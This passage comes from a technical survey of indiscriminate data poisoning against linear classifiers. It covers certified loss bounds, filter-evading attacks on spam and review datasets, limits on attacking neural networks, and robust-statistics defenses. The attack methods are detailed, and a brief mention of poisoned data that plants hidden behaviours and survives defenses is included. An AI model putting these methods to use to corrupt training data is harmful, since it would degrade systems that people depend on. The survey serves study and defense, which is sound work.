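With α = 0.3, the change comes at r = 4.33. A filter with r = 3 gives a bound of 0.9, and one with r = 5 gives 1.3.

These similar-looking bounds describe very different situations. When r = 3, the poisoned points can push θ down at a rate of at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, while the clean points push it up at a rate of 1 until it reaches 1. So no attack can bring θ below 1, and the true clean loss is 0 under every attack. The bound of 0.9 comes entirely from loss on poisoned points that the model does not fit. When r = 5, an attacker who places all the poisoned points at the edge of the feasible set drives θ to −0.25. That model fits the poisoned points perfectly but misclassifies every clean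 point, and its clean loss is 1.25, just under the bound of 1.3.

The first bound is so loose because it adds the poisoned points' loss. The inequality always holds, but it is close to an equality only if the trained model fits the poisoned points well.

The example also shows why a model trained on unfiltered data is vulnerable. With 1,000 clean points and one poisoned point, α is 0.001, and the attacker wins if the poisoned point is allowed to lie more than 1,001 from its class mean.

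### An algorithm that gives a bound and an attack

To minimise U(θ) on real data, Steinhardt and colleagues used a method from online learning, the study of learners that face a sequence of losses one at a time. The algorithm starts at θ = 0 and runs for αn rounds. In each round it does the following:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ, and add it to the attack.
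2. Compute U(θ), and keep the lowest value so far as the bound U*.
3. Compute the gradient of the clean loss plus α times the gradient of the loss at the new point.
4. Subtract this gradient from a running total z, and set θ = z/λ. The divisor λ starts at 1/η, where η is the step size, and grows only when θ would otherwise become longer than ρ.

At the end, U* is an upper bound on M, and the αn collected points are a candidate attack. Training a model on the clean data and these points gives a training loss that is a lower bound on M. This lower bound holds even if the candidate isn't the best possible attack, because M is the most that any attack can achieve.

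The gap between the two bounds closes because of a property called regret. Let f_t(θ) be the clean loss plus α times the loss on the point chosen in round t. The learner's regret is its total loss over all the rounds minus the total loss of the best single θ chosen with hindsight:

Regret = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ).

The chosen point is the worst one for θ_t, so f_t(θ_t) is exactly U(θ_t). Averaged over the αn rounds, f_t(θ) is exactly the training loss of θ on the clean data and the attack together. Dividing the regret by the number of rounds therefore gives

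average regret = average of U(θ_t) − training loss under the attack.

U* is the lowest of the U(θ_t), so it is no higher than their average. The gap between U* and the attack's training loss is therefore at most the average regret. For a convex loss and a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so using four times as many poisoned points halves the guaranteed bound on the gap.

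In the one-weight example with r = 5 and α = 0.3, suppose the algorithm considers only points with label +1 and first picks the one at x = −4. The gradient is −1 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.2, so θ becomes slightly negative. The worst point is then at the other edge of the feasible set, x = 6, where the gradient is −1 − 0.3 × 6 = −2.8, and θ jumps back above zero. The steps balance when fourteen of every fifteen poisoned points are at −4 and the other is at 6. The lowest training loss on that mixture is 1.3, equal to the upper bound.

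A vanishing gap shows that the algorithm has found M, but not that M is close to the harm on clean data. With r = 3 the gap also closes, at 0.9, but the attack has no effect. Koh and colleagues later identified this as the attack's main weakness when α is small. It can choose points with such a high loss that the trained model doesn't fit them, and a loss-based filter can also remove those points easily.

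### Two image datasets that resist attack

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested support vector machines on two datasets, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, with an oracle that combined both filters as the defense. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images, all 1s and 7s from MNIST. Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 numbers taken from inside an Inception-v3 network. Without poisoning, both classifiers had about 1% error.

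A bound on the hinge loss also bounds the error, because a misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1. At α = 0.3, which is almost 4,000 poisoned images for MNIST-1-7, the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried, including their own, raised the test error above 4%.

Their attack reached the upper bound on the training loss, as the theory predicts. Except at small α, the model also fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so nearly all of that loss came from clean data. The bound is therefore much tighter here than in the one-weight example with r = 3. The researchers suggest that any point that can pass these filters is easy to fit without giving up much accuracy elsewhere.

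Two older attacks were less effective than the new one. One, which adjusts the poisoned points by following the gradient of the test loss, seemed to get stuck at poor solutions. The other, which adds copies of clean points with the opposite label, was too weak. The new attack could have spread its points out, but it put most of them close to a single location on the edge of the feasible set.

The image experiments did not require the attacker's pixel values to be valid, which gives the attacker extra freedom and makes the certified bounds more conservative. Training loss probably approximates test loss least reliably on Dogfish, which has more features than training images. Even so, the best attack found produced a 4% error and the bound is 10%, which leaves little room for a much stronger attack on this oracle.

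### Two text datasets that do not

The Enron training set had 4,137 emails and 5,166 distinct words, and the IMDB set had 25,000 reviews and 89,527 distinct words. Poisoned text has to correspond to a possible document, so its word counts must be whole numbers, which makes the worst feasible point much harder to find. For the upper bound, Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractional counts, which keeps the bound valid but loosens it. To attack Enron, they used a solver that looks for good whole-number solutions. IMDB was too large for the solver, so they rounded fractional counts up or down at random.

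The IMDB attack raised test error from 12% to 23% with 750 planted reviews (α = 0.03), even though every planted review had to pass an oracle filter. The attack also did substantial damage on Enron. The upper bounds were well above what the attacks achieved, so the true worst case for these datasets could be considerably worse.

One NeurIPS reviewer objected to drawing conclusions about a dataset from such results, because the attack was designed for one type of model and another type might resist it. The 23% figure does apply only to a support vector machine with these filters, but one successful attack is enough to refute a claim that this combination is secure.

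### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Steinhardt and colleagues attributed the difference to geometry. In MNIST-1-7, the means of the two classes are far apart compared with the size of the feasible set. IMDB has a huge vocabulary, and most of the words are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. These words enlarge the feasible set without moving the class means apart, which gives the attacker more room to place poisoned points.

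In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this measurable. They projected the data onto the weights of a model trained on clean data, then measured the distance between the class means, the spread within the classes, and the width of the set of points the attacker may use. They ran four leading attacks at α = 0.03 against support vector machines with no filter and recorded the largest rise in error. Adult is a census dataset, and the MNIST rows refer to pairs of digits.

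| Dataset | Error without poisoning | Rise in error, percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

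Accuracy on clean data predicts vulnerability to poisoning poorly. Adult has by far the highest error without poisoning but is among the hardest to damage. Enron's error starts at 2.9% and rises sharply under attack. MNIST-1-7 resists these attacks even without a filter, so at small α much of its resistance comes from the data and the limited range of pixel values.

Suya and colleagues proved a bound that resembles U(θ) evaluated at the clean model. It equals the clean model's loss plus α times a term that grows with the width of the permitted set. They also solved a simple case exactly, with one input, normally distributed classes and a weight of either 1 or −1. The best attack there uses at most two distinct mislabeled points, one at each end of the permitted range. It either reverses the sign of the weight, as in the one-weight example with r = 5, or only shifts the threshold. For real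 datasets, they claim only a correlation between their measures and the damage, though they suspect the relationship is causal.

Their results suggest that a filter helps by narrowing the permitted set. When they protected Enron with sphere and slab filters, the separation divided by the width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but the error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. Better features may help more. When they used features from better-trained image networks to tell trucks from ships, the damage fell steadily as both measures rose, with a correlation of −0.98.

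### When the attacker can move the filter

All the certified figures for MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish at α = 0.3 depend on an oracle. With a data-dependent filter, the attacker can also use each poisoned point to shift the means that determine which points the filter keeps.

The one-weight example shows how much this can matter. With α = 0.3 and r = 3, the oracle made every attack harmless. But if the attacker labels all the poisoned points +1 and places them at x, the mean of that class becomes (0.5 + 0.3x)/0.8. The distance from x to this new mean is only 0.625 times its distance from the true mean, so a poisoned point can lie up to 4.8 from the true mean and still pass the filter. Placing the poisoned points at −3.8 moves the class mean from 1 to −0.8. The filter then keeps every point, clean or poisoned, and training drives θ below zero, which misclassifies every clean point. With α = 0.05,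 the same attack increases the allowed distance only from 3 to 3.3, which is far too little to matter.

In higher dimensions, the attacker can also rotate the slab by moving one class mean. This changes the direction of the line between the means, so the slab filter measures distance along the wrong direction. In the MNIST-1-7 attack, almost all the poisoned points sat at one location, which moved their class mean far enough to let them lie well beyond the mean of the other class. The sphere filter alone did not remove them.

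Computing a bound is also harder, because the attacker's best choice is no longer a set of identical points. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the attacker needs at most four distinct locations against a support vector machine, two for each class. In each class, points at one location have a positive loss and cause the harm, while points at the other have zero loss and only move the class mean. Any further locations can be merged. If two points of the same class both have a positive loss, moving both to their average leaves the class mean and the total loss unchanged, and the average still passes the filter.

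For fixed shares of poisoned points at the four locations, the problem depends only on the inner products of seven vectors (the four locations, the two clean class means and θ), so it can be written as a semidefinite program on a 7 × 7 matrix. Steinhardt and colleagues then tried many random choices of the shares and kept the one that did the most harm.

| Dataset, at α = 0.3 | Error without poisoning | Error under the best attack, oracle filter | Error under the best attack, data-dependent filter |
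|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

The 40% for MNIST-1-7 is far above the 7% that the oracle certificate permits, so that certificate does not cover a filter whose means the attacker can influence. Koh and colleagues later found a similar effect with a different, gradient-based attack on MNIST-1-7 at α = 0.3. The attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when they treated the filter as fixed, and by 7.5 points when they updated it as the attack progressed.

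At α of 0.05 or less, MNIST-1-7 remained safe, with a worst training loss of 0.12. Attackers rarely control 30% as many points as the defender, so the small-α result may be more relevant in practice. But it has weaker support than the oracle results because the set of permitted attacks is no longer convex, so the bound is not guaranteed to match the loss that the attack achieves. A random search over the shares can also miss the worst case, which would make the bound too low.

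The analysis also leaves out some attacks. It requires every poisoned point to pass the filter. This doesn't limit the attacker when the filter is fixed, since discarded points have no effect. But when the filter depends on the data, even discarded points help set the means, so an attacker could let some points be discarded in order to shift them. Koh and colleagues also mention, but do not use, attacks that make the filter discard especially useful clean points.

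### Where the bound applies

Steinhardt and colleagues describe their method as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage. The calculation needs the clean data, which a defender doesn't have if the dataset may already contain poison. A developer could test a filter on several known image datasets to gain some confidence in it before using it on new data, but the certified bound would not apply to the deployed system.

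The bound also requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks trained end to end. With a non-convex loss, an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, and then the defender's model would not be the minimiser the proof assumes. The algorithm could still suggest attacks on such models. Apart from convexity, the method needs only an efficient way to find the worst feasible point, so it could handle other filters, such as a language model that rejects implausible text.

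Because the bound limits an average, it offers little protection against targeted poisoning. A certified error of 7% still allows an attacker to get one chosen email through every time. Koh and colleagues note that using the training loss in place of the test loss makes sense only if the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data, which is not true when the attacker targets a few selected inputs.

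Researchers have since extended certificates to models trained by gradient descent. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of poisoning on a training run when the attacker knows the data, the architecture, the settings and even the initial weights. Its certificates are sound, meaning that the actual harm never exceeds the bound, but they may be incomplete, so they can fail to certify a safe model. In February 2026, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* claimed the first general framework that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training procedures. Like the exact methods for certifying trained networks, it will probably be limited to small models for some time.

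## Attacks built to pass data filters

An attacker who poisons training data faces one optimization problem nested inside another. The inner problem belongs to the defender, whose training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise C(θ) + P(θ), the loss on the clean points plus the loss on the poisoned ones. The attacker's own problem is to

choose poisoned points in F that maximise T(θ̂), where θ̂ minimises C(θ) + P(θ).

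T is the test loss, and F is the feasible set of points that the filter keeps. This bilevel problem is usually intractable to solve exactly, and the attacks differ mainly in how they avoid retraining the model for every change to a poisoned point. The minimax attack of Steinhardt and colleagues avoids this by replacing T with the training loss, which works badly when the attacker controls only a small share of the data.

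### Following the gradient through training

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov estimated T on a validation set, a separate sample of labelled data that the attacker collects. Their attack places one point at a time:

1. Copy a training point from one class and give it the label of the other class.
2. Train a support vector machine on the clean data and this point.
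3. Compute how the hinge loss on the validation set would change if the poisoned point moved slightly.
4. Move the point a small step in the direction that raises this loss, and repeat from the second step until the loss stops rising.

The third step is possible because the best weights depend smoothly on the training points. As long as no training point crosses the margin, the equations that define the best weights still hold, and differentiating them shows how far the weights move.

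The main test used pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with only 100 training images. In the runs shown, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, clearly more than a randomly chosen mislabelled image did. The attack made the poisoned images look more like the class they were labelled as, so a 7 labelled "1" developed a straighter lower stroke. Training sets this small exaggerate the danger. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) kept α at 3% in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* and found that this attack grew weaker as the training set grew.

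The attack also does not account for filters. Against a linear model, the damage can keep growing as the poisoned point moves away from the data, so Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had to limit how far it could go. A filter that removes distant points stops the attack from doing damage this way. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tested could evade common filters. Even when they added a step that moved each point back into the feasible set, the gradient attack could not raise the error on Enron above 10% at α = 0.03. Each poisoned point had started from a different email and ended up far from the others, so it was easy to detect.

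### Five filters and two ways past them

Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to get past data filters. Their attacker adds at most 3% poisoned data. The defender fits a filter to the mixed data, discards the 5% of each class that looks most anomalous, and trains a support vector machine on the rest, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights. The researchers tested five filters separately and judged each attack by the lowest error it caused across the five.

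- The distance filter is the sphere filter under another name.
- The slab filter, as before, checks only the direction between the two class means.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points that it fits worst.
- The singular-value filter finds a few directions that account for most of the data and removes points that lie largely outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

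An attacker can defeat the nearest-neighbour, singular-value and loss filters by clustering the poisoned points. Each poisoned point then has close neighbours. The singular-value filter is also more likely to include the cluster's direction among its main directions, and the model trained for the loss filter is more likely to fit the poisoned points, since fitting one fits them all.

The distance and slab filters depend on class means, which 3% of the data can hardly move, so clustering does not defeat them. To pass them, the attacker searches only inside the feasible set, refits the filters to the poisoned data, and searches again. Refitting added only a few percentage points of error on Enron, so in most experiments Koh and colleagues computed the class means once, from the clean data.

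A defender could delete repeated points, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy without breaking up the cluster. For emails and reviews, the new attacks round fractional word counts at random, as the 2017 attack on IMDB did, so that a count of 0.1 becomes 1 with a probability of 10%. This preserves the average but increases the point's L2 norm. A thousand counts of 0.1 have a norm of about 3.2 before rounding and about 10 afterwards, enough to fail a distance filter. Koh and colleagues therefore limited the expected squared distance after rounding, which they could write as linear constraints. They also used each rounded point two or three times to keep the attack concentrated.

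### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned points need not make the attack less efficient. Their theorem assumes that the filter is fixed and that the inputs it keeps for each label form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted inputs is also permitted. If some set of poisoned points makes a two-class support vector machine learn the weights θ̂, then at most as many points, placed at two locations, one for each class, will make it learn the same θ̂.

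The proof uses the fact that training ends where the gradients of the clean points, the poisoned points and the penalty add up to zero. At a given θ̂, the clean points and the penalty contribute a fixed amount, so any poisoned set whose total gradient cancels that amount produces θ̂. A point with a positive hinge loss contributes −yx, and a point beyond the margin contributes nothing.

Suppose θ̂ = (0.5, 0) and two poisoned points with label +1 lie at (−4, 0) and (−2, 2). Their scores are −2 and −1, so both have a positive loss, and their gradients add up to (6, −2). Two copies of the midpoint, (−3, 1), have the same total gradient. The midpoint's score is −1.5, so it also has a positive loss, and convexity guarantees it passes the filter. Repeating this merges all the useful points in each class into one location.

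The distance, slab, loss and singular-value filters all have convex feasible sets. The nearest-neighbour filter does not, but tight clusters still pass it. The theorem may require fractional copies of a point, and it assumes a fixed filter, whereas a real filter changes when the points merge. Koh and colleagues expect that change to favour the attacker, since clustered points tend to look more normal. The result also holds for logistic regression. For a support vector machine with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct points are enough, or 90 for the ten digits of MNIST.

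On Enron, 3% of the training set is about 124 emails, so the theorem reduces the search from 124 points to two.

### Influence, KKT and min-max attacks

The influence attack improves on the gradient attack of 2012. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training point changed, without retraining. For a poisoned input x̃, the gradient of the test loss is proportional to

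−gᵀH⁻¹M.

Here g is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and M describes how moving x̃ changes its pull on the weights. H measures how sharply the training loss curves, and the weights move less in directions where it curves more sharply. The attack moves its two points along the gradient given by the formula, then returns each one to the nearest point of the feasible set. The hinge loss is made of straight pieces and has almost no curvature, so the attack uses a smoothed version. Each step takes a lot of computation, and the search can get stuck at a poor solution.

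The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a minimum, starts by choosing the weights the attacker wants the defender to learn, which Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters. A good decoy misclassifies much of the test data but fits the clean training data fairly well, since training would otherwise settle on other weights. They generated decoys by adding copies of selected test points with flipped labels to the clean data and training a model on the mixture. After dropping the less promising decoys, they had 48 for Enron. For each decoy, the attack looks for two places to put poisoned points so that their gradients cancel the gradient of the clean data. With a fixed split of poisoned points between the classes, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly, and Koh and colleagues tried seven splits. Aiming at a very harmful decoy that the poisoned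 data could not quite reach sometimes did more damage than reaching a less harmful one.

The min-max attack uses the 2017 algorithm but allows only points whose loss under a decoy model is at most 0.25. Points that the current model fits badly and the decoy fits well pull the current model towards the decoy. Once the current model is close to the decoy, it fits these points too, so they pass the loss filter. Without the 0.25 limit, the loss filter held the error on Enron to 10.0%.

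| Attack | How it avoids retraining | Enron error at α = 0.03 | Time to reach 17% error | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Estimates the effect of small moves from the curvature of the loss | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Slow, and can get stuck |
| KKT | Chooses the weights first, then solves for the points | 22.5% | 27 seconds | Needs good decoys and a convex feasible set |
| Min-max | Uses the training loss in place of the test loss | 23.7% | 28 minutes | Needs good decoys, and suits only indiscriminate attacks |

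These figures are for attacks that fixed the class means in advance. With refitting, the influence attack reached about 21%. It was by far the slowest attack, even though it was the only one that used a graphics processor.

### What the attacks achieved

The min-max attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24%. On IMDB it raised the error from 12% to 29% with 750 planted reviews, and the KKT attack raised it to 27.8%. The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB. Koh and colleagues tested only the influence attack on the two-class image datasets. It raised the error from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. This agrees with the earlier certificates. Models trained on all ten MNIST digits were easier to attack, and the min-max attack raised their error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

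The distance filter was essential, and the slab filter also helped. When Koh and colleagues removed the slab filter, the influence attack reached 4% error on MNIST-1-7 with only 1% poisoned data. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters added almost no protection. The attacker's control over the inputs also mattered. An attack that could only add existing emails with flipped labels raised the error on Enron by 2 percentage points, even though the distance filter was the only defence.

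### Regularization and the attacker's ignorance

A heavier penalty on large weights can make a poisoning attack more damaging, even though it limits how much any one training point can change the model. Koh and colleagues designed attacks on Enron for a penalty strength of λ = 0.09, then varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. Under the distance filter, the error generally rose with λ. This filter does not depend on the model, so the same poisoned points were doing more damage. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily penalised model has less freedom to fit the poisoned and clean points at the same time, so it fits the clean ones worse. The result also suggests that the attacks do not work through overfitting, which a heavier penalty should reduce.

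A small penalty does not protect against every attack. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused less than 10% error under the distance filter, but the min-max attack caused 22%. A heavier penalty can also make the loss filter more effective, because the model changes and some poisoned points no longer fit it.

Koh and colleagues tested two other mismatches. In one, the defender made a single pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent instead of training to the exact minimum. In the other, the defender used the logistic loss while the attacker prepared for the hinge loss. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. This is a serious weakness in the attacks by the paper's standard, which counts only the damage that survives every filter. In principle, an attacker can allow for it by choosing points with a lower loss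 under the decoy.

### How realistic the attacker is

Even in the mismatch tests, the attacker knew the clean training data and the test set. Koh and colleagues also measured the damage on the same test emails that guided the attack, so some of it might not carry over to new mail. The earlier attack on support vector machines used a separate validation set and still raised the test error sharply, so poisoning doesn't require access to the test set. But that experiment had no filter, and it doesn't show how much of the 24% on Enron would remain on new mail.

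A person who read the planted emails might well notice them, because they are lists of word counts that need not correspond to grammatical sentences, and their labels can be plainly wrong. Koh and colleagues assume there is too much data to inspect by hand. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov raise the related problem that a spam filter's users often supply the labels, so the attacker cannot choose them.

Defenders can also detect an attack from the damage it does. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that most indiscriminate attacks would fail a validation check when an outside party trains the model. A jump in error from 3% to 24% would be obvious to anyone with a trusted test set. However, defenders who find that a model is broken still don't know which emails broke it, and an attacker who wants to deny service may not mind being noticed.

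### Neural networks are harder to damage

Koh and colleagues attacked only linear classifiers, and their theory assumes that training finds the single best set of weights. A neural network may end up with different weights if training starts from different random values. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested older attacks and a new one designed for neural networks on the full MNIST dataset at α = 0.03. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

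| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max, 2018 version | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Lu and colleagues' attack | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

The back-gradient attack differentiates through several steps of training and took 2,153 hours on the convolutional network, while the new attack took 75. The new attack trains a second network that turns clean images into poisoned ones in one batch, without changing their labels. Its gradient has the same form as the influence function's, but the attacked network takes 20 training steps for each step of the attack, to keep it closer to a fully trained model. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41%, which is the largest drop in these experiments but still much smaller than the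 damage to the Enron filter.

The weakness might lie in the attacks themselves or in the limits of what poisoned data can do. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared poisoning with editing the weights directly. The 2022 attack changed the weights of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% of their size and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct edit of at most 50% lowered it by 24.78 points. Far more harmful weights therefore exist nearby, but training on 3% poisoned data did not lead to them.

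Part of the reason is that any poisoned set has limited influence. Take logistic regression with target weights w, and let c be w·g, where g is the average gradient of the clean loss at w. If c is positive, the clean data pull the weights back towards zero. A poisoned point can counter this pull by at most about 0.28, because its pull fades once the model fits it well. An attack can therefore make the defender learn w only if the poisoned fraction α is at least c/0.28. If c is 0.014, the attacker needs at least 5% poisoned data, wherever the points lie. This threshold determines how many copies the attacker needs, in addition to the number of locations given by the two-point theorem. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, since a single point can pull as hard as the attacker likes.

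The threshold applies to a single target, and an equally harmful target may need less. In the one-weight example with the hinge loss, where the corresponding limit is 1 instead of 0.28, weights of −0.25 and −0.01 both misclassify every clean point. The first requires an α of at least 0.25, but the second requires only 0.01. To reach −0.01, the attacker would have to place the points 100 units out, so the filter is the main obstacle in that case. For a neural network, balancing the gradients also doesn't guarantee that training will end at the chosen weights. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that a refined KKT attack, aimed at well-chosen weights, did significantly more damage than earlier attacks on a range of models.

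Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. Even if clean data follow a normal distribution and the defender knows that distribution exactly, an attacker can substantially shift the averages with points that look ordinary. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of poisoning, which plants chosen behaviours instead of raising the overall error. They report in *Phantom Transfer* that their poisoned data survived eleven data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample.

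## Learning methods with guarantees when some data is corrupt

A filter that checks training points one at a time can't stop an attacker whose points each look ordinary. Two families of methods are designed for the case where some bad points pass any such check. Robust statistical methods analyze the points together and limit how far the bad ones can move an estimate. Voting methods train many models on separate parts of the data, so that each bad point can corrupt only one model.

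### A large shift from ordinary-looking points

Suppose the clean points follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions, meaning that each coordinate is independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to about 10,000, so almost every clean point lies between 98 and 102 from the true mean. An attacker places 3% of all the points together at a distance of 100. A filter based on distance from the mean cannot identify these points, because the clean points are just as far away. But the attacker's points move the average by 0.03 × 100 = 3. Without the attack, the average of a million points would be off by only about 0.1.

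Taking the median of each coordinate doesn't help. If the planted points have the value 1 in every coordinate, they lie √10,000 = 100 from the mean and move each median by about 0.039. Together, these shifts across 10,000 coordinates move the estimate by a distance of 3.9. The Tukey median, a different generalisation of the median, is robust in many dimensions, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in the number of dimensions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this conflict between robustness and computation as a long-standing frustration in statistics.

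The planted points do stand out as a group. Along the line from the true mean towards them, the clean points have a variance of 1, but the variance of the whole dataset is

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.97 × 100² ≈ 292.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, built a filter on this effect. When the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, it works roughly as follows:

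1. Remove points that are absurdly far from most others.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining points vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, return the average of the points.
4. Otherwise, remove points that lie far out in that direction and go back to the second step.

In the example, the planted points are 97 away from the overall average along the suspicious direction, while clean points are rarely more than 8 away, so one round is enough to remove all the planted points.

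### Why the remaining error does not grow with the dimension

A cleverer attacker would keep the variance low enough to escape the filter, but would then do little damage. Let q be the share of all points that are corrupt. (With the poisoned fraction α used so far, q = α/(1 + α), so the two are nearly equal when small.) To move the average by a distance s, the corrupt points must lie on average s/q from the clean average in the direction of the shift, which adds at least about s²/q to the variance in that direction. If the filter allows an excess variance of v, the attacker can move the average by at most about √(qv).

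The filter has to tolerate some excess, because this attacker may also delete clean points, which changes the variance slightly. For Gaussian data, a tolerance of order q log(1/q) is enough. Substituting this for v gives an error of order

q√log(1/q).

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this rate for a related method that weights each point instead of removing it. At q = 0.03, the rate is 0.056, ignoring constant factors, compared with the shift of 3 in the plain average. The rate does not depend on the number of dimensions, whereas the errors of all efficient methods known before 2016 grew with it.

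However, the number of dimensions does affect how much data the method needs. In this example the theorem requires about 3 million points, again ignoring constants. It also assumes that the defender knows how the clean data vary around their mean. If the defender must estimate this too, the total variation error (the largest error in the estimated probability of any event) is at most of order q log^(3/2)(1/q), or about 0.2 at q = 0.03. The data requirement then rises to the order of d²/q² for d dimensions, or 10¹¹ points here.

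Real data also rarely have the same variance in every direction. For example, if emails from one department differ greatly from the rest, they create a direction of high variance without any attack. When the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the usual guarantee is an error of order σ√q, which is about 0.17σ at q = 0.03.

### When most of the data may be bad

None of these estimates can work if at least half of the data may be corrupt. The attacker could add a copy of the clean dataset, shifted far away, and nobody could tell which was genuine. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) allow the learner to return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. They call this list-decodable learning, after a similar idea in error-correcting codes.

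The list can be short because a group of bad points that pulls hard towards a wrong answer looks different from the clean data. If it is large enough to matter, it can have its own entry on the list. With only 20% good data, five candidate means are enough. If the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction and a share g of all the points is good, the closest candidate is within a distance of order

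σ√(log(2/g)/g)

of the true mean. For g = 0.2, this is about 3.4σ, ignoring constants, whatever the number of dimensions. When g is at least 0.51, the list needs only one entry.

The algorithm first gives each data point its own set of parameters and fits each set to its point, but requires all the sets to lie within one small ellipse. Bad points can then affect the parameters of good points only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and the algorithm removes points that stretch it too much. It then groups the remaining parameters into clusters and runs again on each cluster.

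A list of five spam filters is of little use without a way to choose between them. Charikar and colleagues show that a small set of verified data is enough to make the choice, and that the number of verified points needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the list. A company could therefore collect a large untrusted dataset and check a few examples by hand. This approach depends on those examples being genuine.

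The theory gives much stronger guarantees for estimating means than for training classifiers. For logistic regression on Gaussian data, the general bound from Charikar and colleagues allows an extra loss of order 1/√g, where g is the fraction of good data. Ignoring constants, that is at least 1. A classifier with every weight at zero, which guesses at random, has a loss of only 0.69, so they call the bound essentially vacuous here. Their guarantee is also weak when nearly all the data are good, because the guaranteed error does not shrink to zero as the corrupt share does.

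### Resilience

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, asked what property of the clean data makes recovery possible. A set of points is (σ, q)-resilient around a centre μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − q of the points has a mean within σ of μ. Deleting a few points from such a set, however carefully chosen, barely moves the mean.

Resilience concerns deletions, but it also protects against additions. Suppose that (1 − q)n of n points are clean, with q below one half. The defender searches for any resilient subset of size (1 − q)n and returns its mean. This subset may contain bad points, but it must share at least (1 − 2q)n points with the clean set, so at most a share q/(1 − q) of each set lies outside the overlap. If deleting that share moves either set's mean by at most σ, the mean of the shared points is within σ of both means, which are therefore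 at most 2σ apart.

In the example with 10,000 dimensions and q = 0.03, the worst deletion removes the most extreme 3.1% of clean points in one direction. With enough data, this moves the mean by about 0.072, so the defender can recover the true mean to within about 0.144. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of dimensions either.

The argument shows that the data contain enough information, but it does not give a practical method, because the general search takes exponential time. For the ordinary L2 norm, the paper also proves that any sufficiently resilient dataset contains a core of at least half its points with bounded variance in every direction. This helps explain why efficient methods can work by checking variance, even though resilience is a condition on a vast number of subsets.

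### Filtering gradients instead of inputs

A spam filter's training points influence it through their gradients, and a poisoned email can have a large effect on the weights even if its word counts look normal. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore applied the spectral filter to gradients:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. For every training point, compute the gradient of its loss at the learned weights, and subtract the average gradient.
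3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction, and remove the points with the highest scores.
5. Retrain and repeat.

When training ends, the gradients of the clean and poisoned points roughly cancel. A few poisoned points can therefore keep the weights far from where the clean data would put them only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. Such gradients raise the variance in that direction, as the cluster of planted points did in the Gaussian example.

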